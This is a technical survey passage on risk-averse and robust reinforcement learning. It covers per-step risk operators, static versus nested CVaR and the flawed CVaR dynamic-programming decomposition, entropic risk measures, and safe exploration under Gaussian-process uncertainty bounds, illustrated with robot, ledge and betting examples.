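### Applying the operator at every transition

The ledge table applies the operator once, to the expected cost of the whole job. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) shows that this arrangement covers several problems that researchers had studied separately. The mean gives planning for the average model, VaR gives the percentile criterion, and the worst case gives robust planning. The paper also shows that, under mild conditions, the mean, the worst case and the best case are the only measures based solely on the distribution of the return that allow dynamic programming.

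Queeney and Benosman's method keeps dynamic programming by applying a coherent distortion measure at every transition. Let Q(s, a) be the risk-adjusted total cost of taking action a in state s and then following the policy π. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ ρ( E[ Q(s′, a′) | p ] ).

The expression inside the brackets averages over the next state s′ and the next action a′ under one transition model p. The operator ρ then acts on the variation in this average across the models in μ. For one crossing of the ledge, the Wang transform raises the probability of a fall from 0.01 to 0.028.

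A second Q function does the same for reward, with the operator reversed so that low rewards get the extra weight. The agent looks for the policy that earns the highest risk-adjusted reward while keeping risk-adjusted cost within the safety budget. The method assumes that μ is rectangular, with a separate distribution for each state and action.

Queeney and Benosman prove that this problem is equivalent to a distributionally robust one, in which the policy must meet the budget under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set. The proof uses the dual form, in which the risk operator at each state and action equals a maximum over permitted reweightings of μ. Replacing the operator with that maximum turns the equation above into the one for distributionally robust planning, so both equations have the same solution, and averaging it over the starting states and actions gives the same total. Rectangularity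 allows the worst reweighting to be chosen independently at each state and action.

The equation also has only one solution, and repeated updates converge to it. Suppose two guesses for Q differ by at most d anywhere. By monotonicity and translation invariance, their risks also differ by at most d, and multiplying by γ reduces this bound to γd. This property, called contraction, lets the designer use ordinary reinforcement-learning updates.

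### Sorting and weighting the samples

The equivalence explains what the policy guards against, but the algorithm does not have to search for the worst distribution. It needs data from only one training environment and creates the other models by altering the recorded transitions.

If the agent moves from s to s′ in training, an altered model takes it to s + (s′ − s)(1 + x), where x is a random vector with a separate value for each coordinate. In the experiments, each value came from a uniform distribution between −0.2 and 0.2, so a robot that moved 10 cm forward in training moves between 8 and 12 cm in the altered versions. The algorithm draws five versions of each transition and calculates c + γQ for each. It then sorts the five results from highest to lowest and averages them with the weights g(i/5) − g((i − 1)/5). For the Wang transform with η = 0.75, the weights are 0.46, 0.23, 0.15,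 0.10 and 0.06. The average becomes the new training target for Q in an otherwise standard safe reinforcement-learning algorithm.

This way of generating models takes little computation, but it restricts μ. A coordinate that didn't change in the recorded transition doesn't change in any altered version. A gust that pushes a stationary robot sideways is therefore outside the ambiguity set, whatever risk operator the designer picks.

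Using only five samples also reduces the safety margin. In the ledge example, which is an extreme case, five models drawn from μ are all good 59 per cent of the time, and the estimated risk is then 0.1 falls. Averaged over many draws, the estimate with the Wang transform is 1.99 falls instead of 2.78, just under the budget of 2. The effect is smaller when the models vary smoothly. If the cost is proportional to a single uniform variable x, five samples give on average about three-quarters of the intended margin. The estimate approaches the exact value as the number of samples grows.

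### How often the safety limit held

Queeney and Benosman tested the method on five simulated tasks, in which a cart had to swing up a pole or a two-legged or four-legged robot had to walk or run. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, each step had a cost of 0 or 1, and the budget was 100. They trained every method with five random seeds and ran the resulting policies in versions of the tasks with altered physics. The second column below gives the percentage of policies that met the budget, across all tasks and test environments. Reward and cost are relative to standard safe reinforcement learning.

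| Training method | Budget met | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe reinforcement learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Altered models, plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Altered models, Wang transform | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Domain randomisation, within the tested disturbances | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, outside the tested disturbances | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

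Training on altered models raised the success rate by 23 percentage points, and the risk operator added 6 more. The operator's effect varied by task. It raised the success rate from 60 to 76 per cent when the two-legged robot walked. When the same robot ran, the rate was 79 per cent without the operator and 76 per cent with it, but with five seeds per task, a three-point difference is weak evidence either way.

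Domain randomisation worked about as well as the altered models when the designer varied the property that later changed in testing, but it was barely better than ignoring uncertainty when the designer varied a different one. The best argument for the altered models here is that they did not require the designer to know in advance which property would change.

Adversarial training had the highest success rate because it met the budget in every test of the four-legged robot. On the other three tasks, the Wang version was 4 to 9 points ahead. In adversarial training, an opponent controlled the robot 5 per cent of the time and chose actions that raised the cost. That is acceptable in a simulator but could be dangerous on a real robot.

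The Wang version exceeded the budget in 20 per cent of cases, even though the theorem guarantees robustness. The theorem applies to exact solutions and to reweightings of the altered models, whereas the experiment used neural networks and physical changes that μ may not cover. Queeney and Benosman stress that safety depends on the designer's choice of μ and ρ.

### Tests by other researchers

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compared Queeney and Benosman's method with its own. The two performed similarly on simulated tasks from the same benchmark suite. On a simulated race car, where the training simulator left out some effects present in testing, only SPiDR met the safety limit. The difference was largest on a real four-legged robot, where policies from Queeney and Benosman's method followed commands in 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's policies completed every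 trial. But As and colleagues ran the older method with its default settings, so poor tuning may have caused some of the falls.

SPiDR trains in many randomised simulators and adds a penalty to the cost wherever they disagree about the next state:

penalised cost = c(s, a) + λ × (variance of the predicted next states).

The real expected cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a term that grows with the distance between the simulated and real dynamics. If the penalty added to the simulated cost is at least as large as that term, a policy that meets the budget in simulation also meets it in reality. Designers can't measure the real distance without real data, so they use disagreement between simulators as a proxy. As and colleagues prove that this works for a suitable penalty weight λ if the mismatch is bounded. But simulators that all leave out the same effect may agree closely, and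 a λ that worked elsewhere may then be too small.

SPiDR penalises any difference between the models' predicted next states, even one that has no effect on safety. A risk operator instead acts on the predicted cost, so models that predict different next states but the same cost add no penalty. However, the operator relies on Q being accurate in states that the agent may never have visited.

As and colleagues describe the older method as lacking formal safety guarantees, although it has a robustness theorem. The theorem holds for the chosen ambiguity set but does not establish that the real environment is in that set. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) raise a similar objection to SPiDR, saying that its guarantee applies to the training procedure and not to a particular policy in a particular environment.

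They propose a final check that could follow any of these methods. An existing safe policy runs in the real environment, and its costs are recorded. To estimate a new policy's costs there, the check multiplies each recorded cost by the probability that the new policy would choose the actions up to that point, divided by the probability that the old policy would. The new policy is deployed only if an upper confidence bound on its expected cost is within the budget. An inaccurate simulator can increase the amount of real data required, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

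The check requires a safe starting policy and a known upper limit on the probability ratios. These ratios can grow quickly. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of ten successive actions, the ratio is 1,024. In practice, the new policy must therefore stay close to the old one.

### When the distribution shrinks with data

Queeney and Benosman's μ stays equally wide however much the agent learns. In a Bayesian risk decision process, μ is a posterior, so caution fades as the evidence builds up. Lin and colleagues plan with the equation

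V(s, μ) = min over a of ρ( E[ c + V(s′, μ′) | p ] ).

V is the lowest risk-adjusted cost for the remaining steps, ρ acts on the distribution of expected cost across models p drawn from μ, and μ′ is the posterior after the next observation. This is the Bayes-adaptive process described earlier, with a risk operator in place of the average over models.

They tested it on a gambler who bets up to 5 units in each of six rounds. A win pays twice the stake, so betting is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above one third. The true chance was 45 per cent, but the gambler had only ten past results to go on. Over 100 such sets of past results, the planners performed as follows:

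| Planner | Average profit | Variance of profit |
|---|---|---|
| Single best estimate | 6.30 | 26.46 |
| Bayesian, CVaR over the worst 60% of models | 8.82 | 9.92 |
| Bayesian, worst case | 2.38 | 7.02 |
| Distributionally robust, no updating | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In 40 of the 100 sets, the estimated chance of winning was below one third. The first planner then never bet, although betting was favourable. The Bayesian planner also started by not betting, but it kept updating on the results and later began to bet. Its higher average profit therefore came largely from updating. More caution made the planner less likely to bet, which lowered profits but made them more consistent. With 100 past results instead of ten, the best-estimate planner earned slightly more, 9.45 against 9.26.

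Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, derive how fast this caution decreases. They consider a fixed policy in a system with finitely many states, with a Dirichlet posterior for each state and action and CVaR taken over the models at every step. As the number of observations N grows, the risk-adjusted value is on average lower than the true value by an amount proportional to 1/√N, so four times as much data halves the safety margin.

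The size of the margin has a simple interpretation. Before discounting, one step in one state contributes a margin of

φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α

standard errors of the estimated next value, where φ is the standard normal density. For the worst 15 per cent of models this is 1.55 standard errors, and for the worst half it is 0.80. The estimate itself also has a random error with a standard deviation of one standard error. At any one state, there is therefore still about a 6 per cent chance that the one-step estimate is too optimistic with the stricter setting, and a 21 per cent chance with the milder one.

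Wang and Zhou also bound the agent's regret, which is the total reward it loses during learning compared with the best policy. For the full reinforcement-learning problem, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode tends to zero. But they could prove this only for a modified algorithm with an exploration bonus, because without the bonus they could not show that a cautious agent tries unfamiliar actions often enough.

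In their experiments on a simpler problem, where actions don't affect later states, an agent that planned for the worst 10 per cent of models had the lowest regret after about 50,000 rounds but the highest after 200,000. It avoided bad options early on but learned less. In a small grid world with holes in the ice, the best level of caution depended on how hard it was to climb out. Of the settings tested, planning for the worst 1 per cent of models worked best when each attempt to climb out had a 10 per cent chance of success, and planning for the worst 20 per cent worked best when the chance was 60 or 80 per cent.

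None of these results is a safety guarantee, because regret measures lost reward and the problem has no separate cost budget. A hole in the ice only delays the player, so the agent can risk falling in to find out how bad it is.

### Adding caution about bad luck

The risk operators above act only on the differences between models. Han and colleagues keep one of these operators as the outer one and add an inner operator that acts on the random outcomes under each model.

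Applying CVaR over the worst 15 per cent in both places is much more cautious than applying it once at the same level. In the unluckiest 15 per cent of jobs on each kind of ledge, the robot averages 0.67 falls on a good ledge and 13.7 on a bad one. The outer operator gives the bad ledge a weight of 0.67 as before, so the result is 9.4 falls, compared with 6.1 when only the outer operator is used. Pooling all possible jobs on both kinds of ledge and averaging the worst 15 per cent gives 6.4.

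Han and colleagues apply both operators at every step and update the posterior as data arrive. They prove that the posterior converges to the true transition model of the training environment. The outer operator therefore has less effect as data accumulate, while the inner one keeps its full effect because more data cannot remove the randomness in the transitions.

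## What goes wrong when risk is measured over a whole sequence of steps?

Queeney and Benosman's method and Han and colleagues' method both apply a risk operator at every step. The ledge's owner is more likely to care about the whole job, for example the average number of falls in the worst 15 per cent of jobs. Static risk is the result of applying the operator once, to the total cost. Nested risk is calculated backwards from the last step, with the operator applied at each step to the immediate cost plus the risk of everything that follows. The two calculations give the same result for an ordinary average but not for CVaR, and some planners designed to calculate static CVaR one step at a time can choose the wrong policy.

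### A plan that reverses itself

Suppose a robot has to make a delivery. Half the time the corridor is clear and the trip incurs no penalty. If the corridor is blocked, the robot must choose between a detour, which always incurs a penalty of 6, and a ledge, where it is equally likely to cross with no penalty or fall and incur a penalty of 10. The robot knows all these probabilities, so the only uncertainty is which outcomes will occur. Its owner wants to minimize the CVaR, which here is the average penalty over the worst half of cases.

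If the robot plans to use the ledge, a quarter of all trips cost 10 and the rest cost nothing, so the worst half costs 5 on average. If it plans to take the detour, the worst half costs 6, so the ledge is the better plan. But if the robot finds the corridor blocked and recalculates from there, the worst half of the outcomes on the ledge are all falls. That half now costs 10, compared with 6 for the detour, so the robot switches to the detour.

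| Choice if the corridor is blocked | Static CVaR before departure | CVaR recalculated at the blockage | Nested CVaR before departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Detour | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The robot's plan had already allowed for everything the robot has learned. Before departure, the trips with a blocked corridor make up the worst half, so the calculation averages over everything that can happen on the ledge. At the blockage, the calculation averages over only the worst half of those outcomes. A risk measure that can reverse a plan in this way is time-inconsistent. Nested CVaR takes the worst half at both points from the beginning, so the detour always scores better.

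### What each choice costs

Nested risk gains this consistency but is more cautious. In the delivery example, the ledge's nested risk is 10, the average cost of the worst quarter of trips, although the owner asked about the worst half. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) gives an example with two random steps and four equally likely outcomes, of which the most expensive cost 4 and 2. Static CVaR over the worst half is 3. Nested CVaR is 4 because it counts only the worse half of the possibilities at each step. Over ten such steps, the nested figure could depend on a single outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,024.

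The difference can become large. Suppose each job requires the robot to cross 100 different ledges, with an independent 1 per cent chance of a fall on each. In the worst 15 per cent of jobs, the robot falls 2.7 times on average. Nested CVaR at the same level raises the chance of a fall on every crossing to 0.01/0.15, or 6.7 per cent, which gives 6.7 falls per job. The robot would fall seven or more times in only about one job in 14,000.

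This also makes nested risk hard to interpret. The robot's owner can understand "the average of the worst 15 per cent of jobs", but averaging over the worst 15 per cent of outcomes at each of 100 steps doesn't correspond to any stated fraction of jobs. Nested risk is easier to compute, though. Ordinary dynamic programming works, and as Rigter notes, there is always a best policy that depends only on the current state. For static risk, the best policy may depend on what has already happened, so the planner has to add information about the past to the state.

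### An opponent with a limited budget

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, explain static CVaR in a way that shows why it is milder. Imagine an opponent who can multiply the probability of each transition by some factor δ, provided that the probabilities at each step still add up to 1. Along every possible sequence of states, the product of the factors must stay within a budget:

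δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ 1/α.

Chow and colleagues prove that the highest expected cost this opponent can cause equals the CVaR of the total cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes.

In the delivery example α is 0.5, so the opponent's budget is 2. If the robot plans to use the ledge, the opponent can double the probability of a blockage or of a fall, making that event certain, but it cannot double both. The expected cost is 5 in either case. Nested risk gives the opponent a new budget of 2 at every step, so it can make both events certain, which raises the expected cost to 10.

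The nested opponent is the one from rectangular robust planning, who can choose the worst model at every step. The opponent with one budget is closer to Mannor and colleagues' limit on the number of deviations, a comparison Chow and colleagues also make. Static CVaR therefore protects against some errors in the transition model as well as bad luck. But as with reweighting models, a transition with zero probability stays at zero.

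To find a policy, Chow and colleagues add the remaining risk level, y, to the state. It starts at α, and 1/y is the budget that the opponent has left. The recursion is

V(s, y) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + γ max over ξ of Σ p(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) V(s′, yξ(s′)) ].

The opponent multiplies the probability of each possible next state s′ by a factor ξ(s′) between 0 and 1/y, and these factors must average 1. If it makes s′ twice as likely, y doubles and the remaining budget halves. When y reaches 1, the opponent can no longer change the probabilities, and V is an ordinary expected cost.

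In the delivery example, the opponent can use its whole budget to block the corridor. The robot then arrives at the blockage with y = 1 and compares average costs, which are 5 for the ledge and 6 for the detour, so it sticks to the original plan.

Since y can take any value between 0 and 1, the algorithm stores V at a limited number of values of y and interpolates between them. Chow and colleagues proved that repeated updates converge. They also believed they had proved that the result was the lowest possible CVaR, and that one calculation gave the best policy for every starting risk level. Many later methods built on their work.

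### Where the recursion fails

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that the dynamic programming recursion correctly calculates the risk of a given policy but can fail when it is also used to choose the policy. Using a finer grid of risk levels does not fix this.

The recursion puts the choices in the wrong order. To minimise CVaR, the agent has to commit to a policy first, and the worst reweighting of the outcomes then depends on that policy. In the recursion, the agent chooses its action after seeing y, which reveals how an imaginary opponent has spent its budget so far. Because the agent can adapt to the opponent's moves, which it could not observe in reality, the recursion underestimates the risk.

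Their counterexample uses rewards, so CVaR is now the average of the lowest outcomes, and higher is better. The agent starts in a good state or a bad state with equal probability. It earns 200 in the good state and must choose one of three actions in the bad state. The goal is to maximize the average reward in the worst half of runs. The rewards below reproduce the values that Hau and colleagues report.

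| Action in the bad state | Reward in the bad state | Average over the worst half of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | −600 with probability 0.25, otherwise 600 | 0 |
| Safe | 0 | 0 |
| Compromise | −100 or 200, equally likely | 50 |

The compromise has the best average over the worst half of runs. With the compromise, a quarter of all runs earn −100 and the others earn 200, so the worst half averages 50. With the gamble, one run in eight earns −600 and the rest of the worst half earns 200, for an average of 0. With the safe action, the worst half consists of the runs that reach the bad state, which all earn 0.

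In the recursion, the opponent chooses a probability w for the bad state, from 0 to 1. With these numbers, the remaining risk level in the bad state also equals w. If w is below 0.5, the opponent can still make bad outcomes much more likely, so the agent plays safe and the expected reward is 200(1 − w). If w is above 0.5, the opponent has less room to do this, so the agent gambles and the expected reward is 400w − 100. The opponent's best choice is w = 0.5, where both formulas give 100.

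The recursion therefore predicts a value of 100, but no policy can achieve more than 50. At w = 0.5 the gamble and the safe action tie, and the true value is 0 whichever one the agent takes. The recursion never selects the compromise, because at every risk level one of the other two actions scores higher.

This error is dangerous because it makes a policy look safer than it is. Hau and colleagues prove that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large and can occur at any risk level strictly between 0 and 1. With the rewards above and a risk level of 0.4, the planner predicts a value of 75 and may choose the gamble, whose true value is −50. The safe action guarantees at least 0.

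### Why the gap opens

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (July 2025), Godbout and Durand identified the exact condition under which the prediction is wrong. They compare two ways of evaluating a policy pessimistically. One reweights complete runs, which gives the true CVaR. The other reweights one transition at a time, as in the recursion, and multiplies the factors along a run to get its total weight. If the policy's actions depend on y, some reweightings of complete runs may be impossible to build one transition at a time.

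In the counterexample, suppose the policy takes the safe action when y is at most 0.5 and gambles when y is higher. The recursion leaves the starting probabilities unchanged, so y stays at 0.5 and the agent takes the safe action. Half the runs earn 0 and half earn 200, which gives the prediction of 100.

The true CVaR of those runs puts all the weight on the ones that earn 0. To do this one step at a time, the opponent would have to double the probability of the bad state, which raises y to 1. But at y = 1 the policy gambles instead of playing safe, so the runs the opponent would need to reweight no longer occur. The recursion therefore leaves out the worst case for the safe action, even though that case can happen in reality.

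Godbout and Durand prove that the prediction is correct if and only if some worst reweighting of complete runs can be matched by a set of risk levels that meets three requirements. The levels must multiply to the right total weights, keep the probabilities at each step valid, and lead the policy to take the actions it actually takes. A policy that ignores y always meets the last requirement, which is why the recursion evaluates such policies correctly.

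They also show that no algorithm could find one policy that is best at every starting level. In the same example, the safe action is best at a starting level of 0.25, the compromise at 0.5 and the gamble at 0.75. In all three cases, y equals 0.5 when the agent reaches the bad state, so a policy that depends only on the state and y would have to take three different actions in the same situation. Godbout and Durand conclude that designers should train a separate policy for each level of risk they care about. Their proofs cover policies that do not randomise, in tasks with a fixed number of steps.

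### What survives

The budget interpretation is still correct for any fixed policy, and the recursion still correctly evaluates a policy that ignores y. Hau and colleagues also prove that a similar recursion finds the best policy for VaR. For VaR, dividing the risk level between the next states and choosing the policy are both maximisations, so their order doesn't matter.

An older approach to CVaR also survives, which Bäuerle and Ott described in 2011. It adds the running total, instead of the remaining risk level, to the state. For rewards, the earlier formula for CVaR becomes

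CVaR(X) = max over z of { z − E[max(z − X, 0)]/α }.

The planner picks a target z and finds the policy with the smallest expected shortfall below it, which is an ordinary planning problem once the state includes the total so far. It repeats this for other targets and keeps the best result. In the counterexample, with a target of 200, the expected shortfall is 100 for the gamble, 100 for the safe action and 75 for the compromise, so the planner chooses the compromise and correctly predicts a value of 200 − 75/0.5 = 50.

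Tracking the running total takes more computation than the recursion over y, because the total can take any value over a wide range, whereas y always lies between 0 and 1, and because planning has to be repeated for each risk level. This is why the recursion over y had seemed attractive. Methods that adjust a policy in small steps to reduce its CVaR also avoid the faulty recursion, but they may stop at a policy that is only locally optimal.

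### Static risk when the model is unknown

So far the transition model has been known. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter et al., 2021) applies static CVaR to the total return when the agent has only a distribution over models. It uses the Bayes-adaptive process described earlier, in which one model applies for the whole episode.

The opponent now has two ways to spend its budget. It can multiply the plausibility of a model p by δ(p), and it can multiply the transition probabilities within that model by factors ξ. For every model and every sequence of states,

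δ(p) × ξ₁ × ξ₂ × … × ξ_T ≤ 1/α.

In the ledge example, the opponent has a budget of 6.67 to divide for the worst 15 per cent of 100-crossing jobs on one ledge. The opponent uses almost all of it to raise the plausibility of a bad ledge from 0.10 to 0.67, which leaves almost nothing for making falls more likely there. The plausibility of a good ledge drops from 0.90 to 0.33, a factor of 0.37, so the opponent can still make runs with falls up to 18 times as likely on a good ledge. This raises the average number of falls on a good ledge from 0.1 to 1.1. The overall average is then 6.4, the same as the figure found earlier by pooling all the jobs.

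Applying CVaR to the models alone gave 6.1. Applying it separately to the models and to chance gave 9.4, because the opponent then has a full budget for each.

The paper treats choosing actions as a game in which the agent and the opponent take turns. The game's state includes the agent's history and the remaining level y. The number of possible histories grows too fast for an exact solution, so the planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the most promising ones. The planner also uses a Gaussian process to help select which of the opponent's moves to try.

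The paper tests the planner on two tasks. In a betting game, the agent starts with 10 units and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds, without knowing the probability of winning. In a driving task, a car crosses a town on four types of road with unknown delays. A section of highway takes 1, 2 or 18 units of time, while a section of lane takes 7 or 8. The table gives the average return in the worst 3 per cent and the worst 20 per cent of 2,000 simulated episodes, each with a model drawn from the prior. In each column, the four risk-averse planners optimised for that column's risk level.

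| Planner | Betting, worst 3% | Betting, worst 20% | Driving, worst 3% | Driving, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search with an opponent | 9.98 | 20.09 | 23.51 | 27.76 |
| Chow and colleagues' recursion, with beliefs | 10.00 | 20.77 | – | – |
| Chow and colleagues' recursion, mean model | 0.00 | 19.33 | 20.65 | 20.42 |
| Small-step policy improvement | 2.90 | 19.85 | 23.92 | 24.70 |
| Tree search for the best average | 0.00 | 17.07 | 5.56 | 21.46 |

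The new planner's advantage is clearest in driving at the 20 per cent level. In betting at that level, the standard errors are about 1, so the four risk-averse planners are hard to tell apart. Caution also lowered the average return. At the 20 per cent level, the new planner averaged 46.84 in betting and 38.33 in driving, compared with 59.36 and 50.16 for the planner that optimised for average return.

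The mean model's zero in the worst 3 per cent of betting episodes comes from the loss of information described at the start. The average chance of losing a round is 1 in 11, so under the mean model, the chance of losing all six is about 1 in 1.8 million. But the prior gives some plausibility to games that the agent nearly always loses, so under the prior the chance is 1.9 per cent.

### Does the counterexample reach the game?

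Hau and colleagues name the 2021 paper among those that relied on the faulty result. The paper states that the best value in its game equals the best achievable CVaR, which is false in general. If the prior puts all its weight on the model in the counterexample, the agent has nothing to learn, and the game reduces to Chow and colleagues' recursion. The agent sees y before it acts, so the game's value is 100, while the best achievable CVaR is 50.

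The published proof assumes that the opponent can produce every reweighting of complete runs that stays within the budget. Godbout and Durand show that this assumption can fail when the agent's actions depend on y. The equality would hold if the agent could not see y, but the planner could then no longer choose the best action separately for each value of y, which the search requires.

The division of the budget between models and transitions remains valid because it concerns a fixed policy. The returns in the table also remain valid because they come from running the policies, not from the game's predictions. But the experiments can't establish how close the planner came to the best possible policy. The paper calls its betting results near-optimal because they match those of the recursion with beliefs, which has the same flaw.

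### A risk measure that is consistent over time

The entropic risk measure avoids the conflict between static and nested risk. For a random cost Z and a risk parameter β > 0, it is

ρ_β(Z) = (1/β) log E[ exp(βZ) ],

where log is the natural logarithm. The exponential gives large costs extra weight. As β approaches 0 the measure approaches the mean, and as β grows it approaches the worst case. If Z has a normal distribution, it equals the mean plus β/2 times the variance.

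Its most useful feature is the tower property. For any other random quantity Y, such as the next state,

ρ_β(Z) = ρ_β( ρ_β(Z | Y) ).

The inner term is the risk after Y is known. Multiplying this term by β and taking the exponential gives E[exp(βZ) | Y]. Averaging that over Y gives E[exp(βZ)], the quantity on the left, so the property holds. The planner can therefore work backwards one step at a time and still get the static risk of the total.

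In the delivery example, under the entropic measure with β = 0.2, the ledge scores 4.8 and the detour 3.9 before departure. At the blockage they score 7.2 and 6, so the robot prefers the detour both times. This is compatible with Benyamine and colleagues' result that almost no risk measure allows dynamic programming, because their result concerns operators that act on each model's expected return, while the entropic measure here acts on the random cost itself.

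β is hard to choose. The measure is not positively homogeneous, so doubling every cost can more than double the risk, and changing the unit of cost changes how cautious the agent is. β also does not correspond to a stated fraction of bad cases.

Entropic value at risk fixes this by searching over β. For the worst fraction α, it is

EVaR(Z) = min over β > 0 of { ρ_β(Z) + log(1/α)/β }.

Entropic value at risk is coherent and never lower than CVaR at the same level, which is never lower than VaR. For the worst 15 per cent of jobs on 100 different ledges, VaR is 2 falls, CVaR is 2.7 and entropic value at risk is 3.5, compared with 6.7 for nested CVaR.

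Entropic value at risk does not have the tower property. Ni and Lai tried to split it across steps the way Chow and colleagues split CVaR, but Hau, Delage and colleagues show that the result can be wrong even for a fixed policy. A planner can instead solve the entropic problem for many values of β and keep the policy with the lowest total. This works because β and the policy are both chosen to minimise that total.

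### RASR and its falling risk level

RASR, the 2022 framework of Hau and colleagues, uses this approach to guard against bad luck and bad models together. It has to deal with discounting first. Because the entropic measure is not positively homogeneous, a discount factor changes the risk parameter:

ρ_β(γZ) = γ ρ_{γβ}(Z).

Costs that start t steps ahead carry a factor of γᵗ, so their risk parameter is βγᵗ. The planner therefore solves

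V_t(s) = min over a of ρ_{βγᵗ}( c(s, a) + γ V_{t+1}(s′) ).

With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the risk parameter falls to 0.35 after ten steps and 0.005 after fifty. The agent becomes less cautious about later steps, so the best policy changes with time. For a task with no end, the planner can switch to the policy with the best average return once the parameter is small enough. Hau and colleagues prove that the loss from doing this shrinks in proportion to γ²ᵀ, where T is the time of the switch. If the planner switched to an arbitrary policy instead, the loss would shrink only in proportion to γᵀ.

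The next state s′ in this equation comes from the mean model, even though RASR is meant to cover model uncertainty. RASR assumes a redrawn model, which reduces to the mean model, as noted earlier. The draws are independent, so the average of the product of the transition probabilities is the product of their averages:

E[ p₀(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p₁(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × … ] = p̄(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p̄(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

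The total cost therefore has the same distribution as under the mean model, and so does any static risk calculated from it have the same value, entropic or not. By the tower property, applying the entropic measure to chance and then to the models gives the same answer as applying it once to the total. If the model is fixed, the same p appears in every factor, and the average of the product is no longer the product of the averages.

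Hau and colleagues tested RASR on three standard problems, using entropic value at risk over the worst 1 per cent of cases. On a river-swimming problem, RASR scored 50, compared with 23 for Chow and colleagues' method and 34 for Behzadian and colleagues' percentile method. On a population-control problem, it scored −7,020, compared with −8,291 for a version with a constant risk parameter, so letting the risk level fall improved the score markedly. But Hau and colleagues redrew the model at every step and scored each policy by the measure that RASR optimises. Several of the rival methods, including the percentile method, assume a fixed model and guard only against model uncertainty.

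The ledge example shows how much the measured risk depends on that assumption. With β = 1, the entropic risk of 100 crossings with a known fall probability q is 100 log(1 + q(e − 1)). For the mean model, where q = 0.01, the risk is 1.7. If the robot uses one ledge throughout, the risk is 0.17 if the ledge is good and 14.5 if it is bad. Combining the two gives a risk of log(0.9e^0.17 + 0.1e^14.5) = 12.2.

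| Risk of falls over 100 crossings | Redrawn model | Fixed model |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic risk, β = 1 | 1.7 | 12.2 |
| Static CVaR, worst 15% | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| Entropic value at risk, worst 15% | 3.5 | 10.1 |

A planner that uses the mean model calculates the same figures as for the redrawn model in both situations. On a single ledge of unknown quality, it would calculate an entropic risk about one-seventh of the correct value.

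The tower property does not require the model to be redrawn. A planner could apply the entropic measure to the Bayes-adaptive process and would get 12.2. It would not need to track a running total or a remaining risk level, but planning over beliefs would still require heavy computation.

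## How can an agent stay safe while it is still learning the dynamics?

A robot learning on a real ledge has to stay within its safety budget from the first episode, when it knows least about the ledge. This problem is called safe exploration. According to *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), it differs from the rest of safe reinforcement learning because every policy during training must be safe, not just the final one. Stopping just before an unsafe state doesn't always work, because some systems can't stop, such as a drone, which falls if it cuts its motors.

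Methods that guarantee safety usually replace the distribution over models with an uncertainty set that contains the true dynamics with high probability and shrinks as data arrive.

### An error bound around the learned model

As before, the next state is f*(z) plus noise, where z is the current state and action, f* is the unknown true function, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ_w. The designer also has a rough prior model m₀, perhaps from a simulator. The argument assumes that the gap g = f* − m₀ is not too complex. Every kernel k comes with a measure of complexity, the norm of its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and the designer must supply a number B that this norm does not exceed. This has two consequences:

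|g(z)| ≤ B √k(z, z),

|g(z) − g(z′)| ≤ B √( k(z, z) + k(z′, z′) − 2k(z, z′) ).

The first limits how wrong the prior model can be anywhere, and the second limits how quickly its error can change. With B = 1 and the earlier kernel's variance and length scale both set to 1, the error is at most 1 everywhere and differs by at most 0.1 between inputs that are 0.1 apart. Data from one part of the ledge therefore provide information about nearby parts.

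After n episodes of T steps each, a Gaussian process gives a mean prediction m_n(z) and a standard deviation σ_n(z) for each coordinate of the next state. Chowdhury and Gopalan derived an error bound for such predictions in 2017. In the form that Vignola and colleagues use, it is

|f*(z) − m_n(z)| ≤ β_n σ_n(z), with β_n = B + √( 2(γ + 1 + ln(d_x/δ)) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every input, every coordinate and every episode at once. Here d_x is the number of state coordinates, and γ is the most information that nT observations could provide about the function. The probability is over the noise in the data. The true function is fixed and need not be a draw from the Gaussian process, so σ_n measures how well the data cover an input rather than how plausible each model is.

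The bound can be loose at first. In the earlier example with a single observation, B = 1 and δ = 0.05 give β = 4.2. The bound on the error at the observed input is then 4.2 × 0.30 = 1.3, which is looser than the limit of 1 already given by the prior assumption. The methods below therefore keep the earlier bounds and use the tightest one at each input.

The uncertainty set F_n contains every model that stays within β_n σ_n of the mean prediction at all inputs. Let J_c(π, f) be the expected total cost of an episode with policy π if f is the true function, and let d be the safety budget (these papers need the letter B for the complexity limit). The agent may run a policy only if

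max over f in F_n of J_c(π, f) ≤ d.

If the error bound holds, the true dynamics f* are in the set of plausible models, so the real expected cost of any permitted policy is at most d. New data shrink the set, which permits more policies.

F_n limits the error at each state and action separately, which makes it rectangular. It keeps the width of the error bound but not the smoothness used to derive it, so its worst model can combine errors that no single plausible function would produce, as in the wind example. The maximum is also intractable to compute for continuous states, so every practical method uses a substitute.

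### Why learning needs a safe start

Before the first episode, the agent has only the prior model and B. If no policy stays within the budget under every model consistent with them, the rule permits no policy and the agent never collects any data.

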